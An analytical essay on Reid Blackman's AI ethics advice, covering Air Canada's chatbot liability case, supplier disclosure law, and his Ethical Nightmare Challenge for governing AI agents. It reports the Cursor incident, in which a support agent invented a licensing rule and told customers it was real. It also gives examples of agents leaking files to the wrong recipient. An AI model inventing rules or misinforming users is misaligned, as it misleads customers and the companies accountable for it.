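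Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

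Blackman wrote that Air Canada lost "because of course it's not the chatbot's fault". He also called the chatbot an LLM, which is doubtful. Moffatt used it in the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. The ruling does not depend on the technology, though, because a company is responsible for what any chatbot on its website tells customers.

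The case is of limited help with Blackman's problem because Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal never considered whether a supplier should share the cost. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. A customer in Moffatt's position can now cite the case as a helpful example. An airline that wants to recover its money from a software supplier must rely on its contract, and a large developer usually has more bargaining power when negotiating one.

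### What the law asks of suppliers

The European Union has adopted a version of the disclosure rule Blackman wanted. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, although they may protect trade secrets. The Act also bans companies from selling or using AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that persuades someone to buy a mattress they don't need would probably not cause enough harm to be banned.

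New EU rules on defective products will cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will be able to claim against the maker of the finished product and, in some cases, the maker of a faulty component, which could include the model's developer. The rules cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's, so a European customer who overpaid because of a chatbot would still have to rely on contract and consumer law.

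Developers have not become more open overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to produce, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of their questions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data, which the supplier in Blackman's example refuses to disclose. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than the average developer and still sell models.

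In November 2025, Blackman released a conversation from almost three years earlier with the philosopher David Danks about how a company can know that a model it bought meets the company's ethical standards. Blackman wrote that the question mattered even more now that so many companies relied on a handful of developers. Another guest, Joanna Bryson, wants governments to treat those developers as utility providers.

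### When nobody seems to be to blame

AI agents add more suppliers, because an agent may use several companies' tools to complete one task. In his interview with People Managing People, Blackman compared an agent's failure to a helicopter crash. Investigators have to find out whether the designer, the manufacturer, the maintenance crew, the pilot or air traffic control was at fault, and no general rule can settle this in advance. He would hold the person who approved an AI system accountable for a negligent or reckless decision, but not for a failure they could not reasonably have foreseen. He also suggests including someone from the supplier on the team that assesses the risks, so that both companies know beforehand which precautions each must take.

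Blackman's exception leaves some harms with nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Blackman discussed it in June 2026 with Fabio Tollon of the University of Edinburgh. On traditional theories, people deserve blame only for what they understand and control. A developer cannot predict everything its model will do, and the company that deploys it understands the model even less. Another cause is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none seems responsible for it. Brian Wong, a philosopher who appeared on the podcast in late 2025, concludes that everyone is responsible for AI's harms to some degree. He may be right, but his conclusion does not settle who should pay for a particular harm, such as the cost of an airline ticket.

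The way companies talk about AI can widen the gap. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's similar attempt to shift responsibility to its AI, but managers inside a company have no tribunal to correct them.

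Tollon separates moral responsibility from moral answerability. Broadly, people are answerable if others can fairly ask them to explain and justify what they did, whether or not they deserve blame. A manager who approved a chatbot after careful tests may not deserve blame for a failure nobody could have predicted, but customers can still ask what those tests covered, why the company launched the chatbot and what it has changed since. To answer them, the company needs a record of what the supplier disclosed, who approved the system and which risks they accepted.

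## Why does he now say that updating AI ethics programs is not enough?

A company's AI ethical risk program has usually been responsible for recording who approved an AI system and which risks they accepted. Blackman told companies to build such programs in 2023. In *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI*, Blackman (2025) warned that existing frameworks dealt mainly with narrow AI, and urged companies to identify the new risks, develop internal resources and train their staff. His second book, "The Ethical Nightmare Challenge", came out on 21 April 2026, and an article in Harvard Business Review followed in May. He now thinks companies should stop updating these programs for each new technology and start from a different method.

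Blackman compares updating an AI ethics program to updating a good cat guidebook for an owner who now has a tiger. Both animals are felines, but a tiger's owner needs a different book. The comparison opens Barnes & Noble's listing for *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*.

His position has changed less than this suggests. The phrase "ethical nightmares" dates from his 2023 advice, and the 2025 article contained the core of the new method. But he has dropped the idea that a company should begin with a statement of values and a policy. He told People Managing People that readers could use two chapters of his first book as "kindling". He said the old approach was reasonable for narrow AI and that he had not known ChatGPT was coming. That is a fair defense of the book, which came out in 2022, but not of his advice in August 2023, when he recommended much the same program to finance chiefs who were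 worried about generative AI.

### Why a new policy arrives late

A Fortune 500 company usually takes at least a year to pass an AI policy for the whole organisation. The fastest Blackman has seen took nine months, and some take two years. His team can draft a policy in a couple of days, according to a summary by The Pedowitz Group, a marketing firm whose founder interviewed him in June 2026. Working groups, outside stakeholders, senior executives and lawyers then comment on the draft, and it has to wait for a place on the board's agenda.

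After the board approves an AI policy, somebody has to tell employees that it exists and translate it for each department and role, which can take years. Blackman's firm was doing this for a consumer goods company that had rewritten its policy to cover generative AI. He thought it was probably the most robust policy any of his clients had passed. Then AI agents appeared, and the policy his firm was still implementing was out of date. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Ethics Programs Are Failing*, retells a similar case from the Harvard Business Review article. A board approved a policy in May 2024 after nearly a year's work, and OpenAI released a new kind of AI less than six months later.

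Blackman's explanation for the delays has changed too. When clients got stuck, one of his colleagues concluded that they didn't care about ethics. Blackman disagreed, because most of the people he dealt with wanted to do the right thing. He first blamed a lack of training. The executives in charge were technologists, and nobody had taught them how to win over the heads of personnel, operations and marketing. Later he decided that the task was too big, since nearly every senior executive had to agree before anything happened.

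A central risk committee causes a further delay. Blackman argues that almost every use of an agent is high risk, so a committee that must review each one will be unable to keep up as the number of agents grows. He does not think one executive can do the job either, because nobody understands all of these systems well enough.

A company could deal with the problem of speed by writing its policies faster. Blackman's stronger argument is that no general list of procedures fits agents, however recent it is. As an illustration, he describes a policy that produces 20 procedures. For a particular agent, perhaps ten will be relevant, ten will be a waste of time, and another ten that the agent needs will be missing. Rewriting the list would not fix this, because the next agent will use different tools for a different purpose.

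This argument is stronger against detailed procedures than against policies in general. A promise never to sell customer data to third parties applies to an agent as well as it did to a loan model, without an update. Blackman's forecast also weakens his point about speed. He told Jeff Pedowitz that AI would take five to ten years to cause real upheaval in large organisations, while Pedowitz expected two to three. If companies adopt agents that slowly, spending a year on a policy is less of a problem. However, employees can start using agents long before their company reorganises around them.

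### What makes an agent harder to govern

Blackman defines an AI agent as a system, usually with an LLM at its centre, that has access to other tools and some autonomy. The tools can include the internet, company databases, an email system or other AI models. Autonomy here means that the user sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it.

Suppose a sales manager wants to tell her top five customers about a price change. With a chatbot, she looks up the customers, asks for a draft, corrects it and sends it herself. With an agent, she gives one instruction. The agent decides which database to search, whether "top" means by revenue or by profit, which addresses to use and what to attach, and then it sends the emails. She may no longer have a chance to notice a mistake before they go out.

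Blackman links three dangers to this arrangement. One is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one tool spreads to the others. If a stock database wrongly shows that a product has sold out, an agent might cancel the orders, email the customers and reorder from a supplier before anyone checks the database.

Another is an emergent failure, which comes from how parts combine, even when each part works. His example for Pedowitz fits this description. A company gives an agent access to customers' financial records and to an email server so that it can send internal documents. The agent sends a client's file to Brian Johnson instead of Barry Johnson. The database and the email server both worked correctly, and neither could have leaked the file without the other. The number of combinations also makes testing difficult. An agent with ten tools can use three of them in 720 different sequences,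 and an agent with 30 tools can use three in 24,360.

The last danger is that agents can make decisions across dozens of pieces of software faster than any person could follow. Blackman argued in 2025 that there would be too much data for anyone to check in real time, according to IDM's *Companies Unprepared for Surge in Autonomous AI Systems*, so companies would have to rely on testing before launch and automatic monitoring afterwards. He described five stages of complexity, from simple predictive tools to networks of agents that deal with other companies' agents. No company he had worked with had the staff or resources for even the second stage.

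Blackman thinks it is misleading to picture an agent as an executive assistant, a single, coherent person. He calls agents "sets of tools cobbled together more or less intelligently" and compares them to a commercial jet or a nuclear plant. When a human assistant sends a file to the wrong Johnson, her manager can ask what happened and tell her to check surnames in future. When an agent does it, the cause could lie in any of its parts, and its explanation is subject to the deliberation problem. In the study BCG summarised, managers caught fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee, which is a practical reason to avoid the comparison.

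### A support agent that invented a rule

An incident at Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, supports part of this account. In April 2025 its AI support agent, "Sam", told users that their licences worked on only one device, a rule it had made up. Fortune (2026) reports that customers cancelled subscriptions and complained in large numbers on the forum Hacker News before the company explained that no such rule existed.

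The agent's autonomy made this error damaging, because customers received the invented rule as if it were the company's decision. But in Fortune's account the error was a hallucination, not a cascade of faults or an unexpected combination of tools. Air Canada's chatbot, which was not an agent, had made a similar mistake. Any support manager who had heard of that case could have listed "the system invents a policy" as something to prevent, without needing a theory of agents. Blackman now recommends this kind of exercise.

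### Starting from nightmares

The Ethical Nightmare Challenge (ENC) asks three questions:

1. What are the ethical nightmares for this organisation, department or AI system?
2. What resources do we have, or need, to avoid them?
3. How will we train people to use those resources?

Blackman prefers nightmares to values because people agree on nightmares more easily. If he asked a board what fair AI looked like, he would get "a billion answers", most of them in conflict. But an HR manager can say at once that it would be a nightmare to discover that the company's software had systematically rejected women over 40. A data scientist can understand that too and look for ways to prevent it. Engineers already work this way when they look for ways a plane could fail. One financial services executive asked Blackman to use a less negative word than "nightmare". Blackman thinks that would be a mistake,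 because employees already know AI can go wrong, and pretending otherwise will not make them more willing to use it.

A nightmare has to be specific enough for a company to choose safeguards against it. "Data gets leaked" is too vague for that. In the case of the email to Brian Johnson, the agent could show the recipient's full name and department before it sends a financial file, or the company could block it from attaching such files at all.

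Teams drawn from several departments answer the questions. Gallagher says each team has five to eight people, including at least one technologist. A team for a new hiring system might have members from HR, data science, legal and risk. The team follows a seven-step method, using a worksheet to list the nightmares and score each one for likelihood and impact. Because the same leak could happen in several ways, the team has to estimate the likelihood of each. For example, employees might often pick the wrong Johnson from an address book but rarely attach the wrong file, and fixing the first problem wouldn't prevent the second. The team uses the scores to decide which nightmares to deal with first. Later it decides whether it has reduced the risk enough to launch the system, and it also has to work out how to monitor the system after launch.

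Companies can form teams for a single project, for a department or at board level. Blackman wants the department's team to help the project teams as well as give them rules. It could keep a list of known nightmares and a library of ways to avoid them, arrange special training, and bring project leaders together every month or quarter. The head of HR could start this without waiting for the rest of the company.

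Blackman advises against updating the program, but he would keep its existing policies and risk committee. Teams use the policies where they help, and the committee takes only the cases a team cannot resolve. A company would still need to correct a policy that gave its teams bad instructions.

### What a team can do with 10,000 adverts

Blackman says a data scientist can make hallucinations rarer by having the model look up facts before it writes, but cannot eliminate them. The manager who runs the business knows where a human check would help. Blackman argues that neither of them can reduce the risk enough alone.

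An agent writes 10,000 adverts for a retailer, and 500 of them (5%) describe product features that don't exist. The data scientist connects the agent to the product database, which cuts the number of false adverts to 100 (1%). A reviewer then reads every advert and catches 80% of the false ones, so 20 reach the public. Without the database, the same reviewer would have let 100 through.

| | False adverts written | Published if the reviewer catches 80% | Published if the reviewer catches 30% |
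|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the technical fix | 500 | 100 | 350 |
| After the technical fix | 100 | 20 | 70 |

The result depends heavily on the reviewer. If they catch only 30% of the false adverts, 70 reach the public. This could easily happen, since only one advert in 100 is now false and people tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right. The errors that survive the technical fix may also be the hardest to spot. If the fix made a careful reviewer careless, published errors would fall from 100 to 70, not to the 20 the retailer expected.

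The reviewer's time also matters, since checking 10,000 adverts at one minute each takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A team might decide to check only adverts for medicines and children's products, where a false claim could hurt someone, and accept more mistakes about details such as a cushion's colour. A general policy is unlikely to contain such a precise rule.

### How many companies train their staff?

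The method depends on training, and Blackman wants everyone in a company to learn how AI goes wrong. In 2025 he wrote that his most successful clients had invested heavily in training before they deployed the technology. Introducing a podcast episode in May 2026, he cited a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey, said that 85% of companies had no training on AI risks for their employees, and called this "just insane". The foundation's chief executive was one of his guests.

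The published findings come from Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a report produced with UNESCO. According to a summary by Thomson Reuters, 31% of companies offer some reskilling or training for a workplace that uses AI, and 69% do not. This figure is less extreme, but it covers a broader kind of training. Both figures could be right, because a company may teach its staff to write better prompts without teaching them about hallucination or automation bias.

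Both figures need some caution. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the data cover 2,972 companies and combine their public disclosures with survey responses. A company that trains its staff but has never said so publicly could be counted as offering no training, so the true share may be higher.

According to the same summary, 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments. If that is roughly right, most companies have no elaborate program to update. Blackman bases his case against the standard approach on his work with large organisations that hired him to build such a program. Other companies still have to decide where to begin, and it is easier to start with a team of six and three questions than with a policy for the whole company.

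### Objections to the new method

A company can avoid disaster and still harm people. Suppose an insurer's AI agent underpays each of 100,000 claims by $3. Customers lose $300,000, but no single customer loses enough to make the news, and a team looking for nightmares may never consider the error. Blackman again answers that people agree more easily about what is very bad. That is a good reason to start with nightmares, but it gives a company no reason to address smaller harms afterward.

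He also lets the client choose the nightmares. When he imagines executives describing one, they worry that "our investors would be pissed off". A team that thinks this way will find harms that might hurt the company but could overlook harms to people with no power to complain. Including someone on the team who handles customer complaints would help.

The method also requires people to predict failures in systems that Blackman calls fundamentally unpredictable. Emergent failures are hard to foresee almost by definition, but a team can often foresee a bad outcome without knowing what will cause it. Software that checks every outgoing email for client records can stop a leak whether the agent confused two names or failed in a way nobody imagined. For the most complex agents, monitoring is therefore more important than the worksheet.

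Blackman's proposal may also be hard to staff. He says companies should form teams only where they need them and skip minor uses, but he also says almost every agent is high risk. A company with 200 agents and a team of six for each would have 1,200 places to fill, and the bottleneck would move from the committee to the people who understand the systems. Shared lists and safeguards from the department teams would save some of this work, though a safeguard written for one agent may not suit the next, a point Blackman himself makes about procedures.

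Laws and standards still call for written policies. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires one, and some companies seek certification because their customers ask for it. Blackman is "a bit of a skeptic" about the standard and has questioned whether it prevents harm. He does not tell companies to ignore such requirements, and his book has a section on combining the ENC with existing practices. In effect, a large company would run both systems, which costs more than running one.

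It is also difficult to show that the method works. Gallagher writes that Blackman's clients are running pilots in six to ten weeks and reducing risk during the pilots, but he gives no figures and relies on Blackman's account. A pilot that ends without a disaster is weak evidence, because a company with a 5% chance of an AI disaster each year would have only about a 1% chance of one in ten weeks, with or without the ENC. Even if ten such companies did nothing, there would be about a 60% chance that all of them got through a year without a disaster. A better test would be to plant 50 false adverts among the real ones, before and after the training, and count how many the reviewers catch.

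Blackman has a financial interest in the answer. He has trademarked the method, and his course site, The Ethical Nightmare Challenge, sells training in it. Companies that paid him for the old program are now potential customers for its replacement. He used to dismiss the claim that AI ethics makes companies faster as "BS", even though it would have helped him "sell more stuff". Since agents arrived, he has come to believe a version of it, because an agent that nobody can steer will cause trouble. But admitting that parts of his book are out of date does little for its sales. A ten-week pilot with two or three teams is also a smaller commitment than a year of policy writing, and a client who sees no benefit can stop after the pilot.
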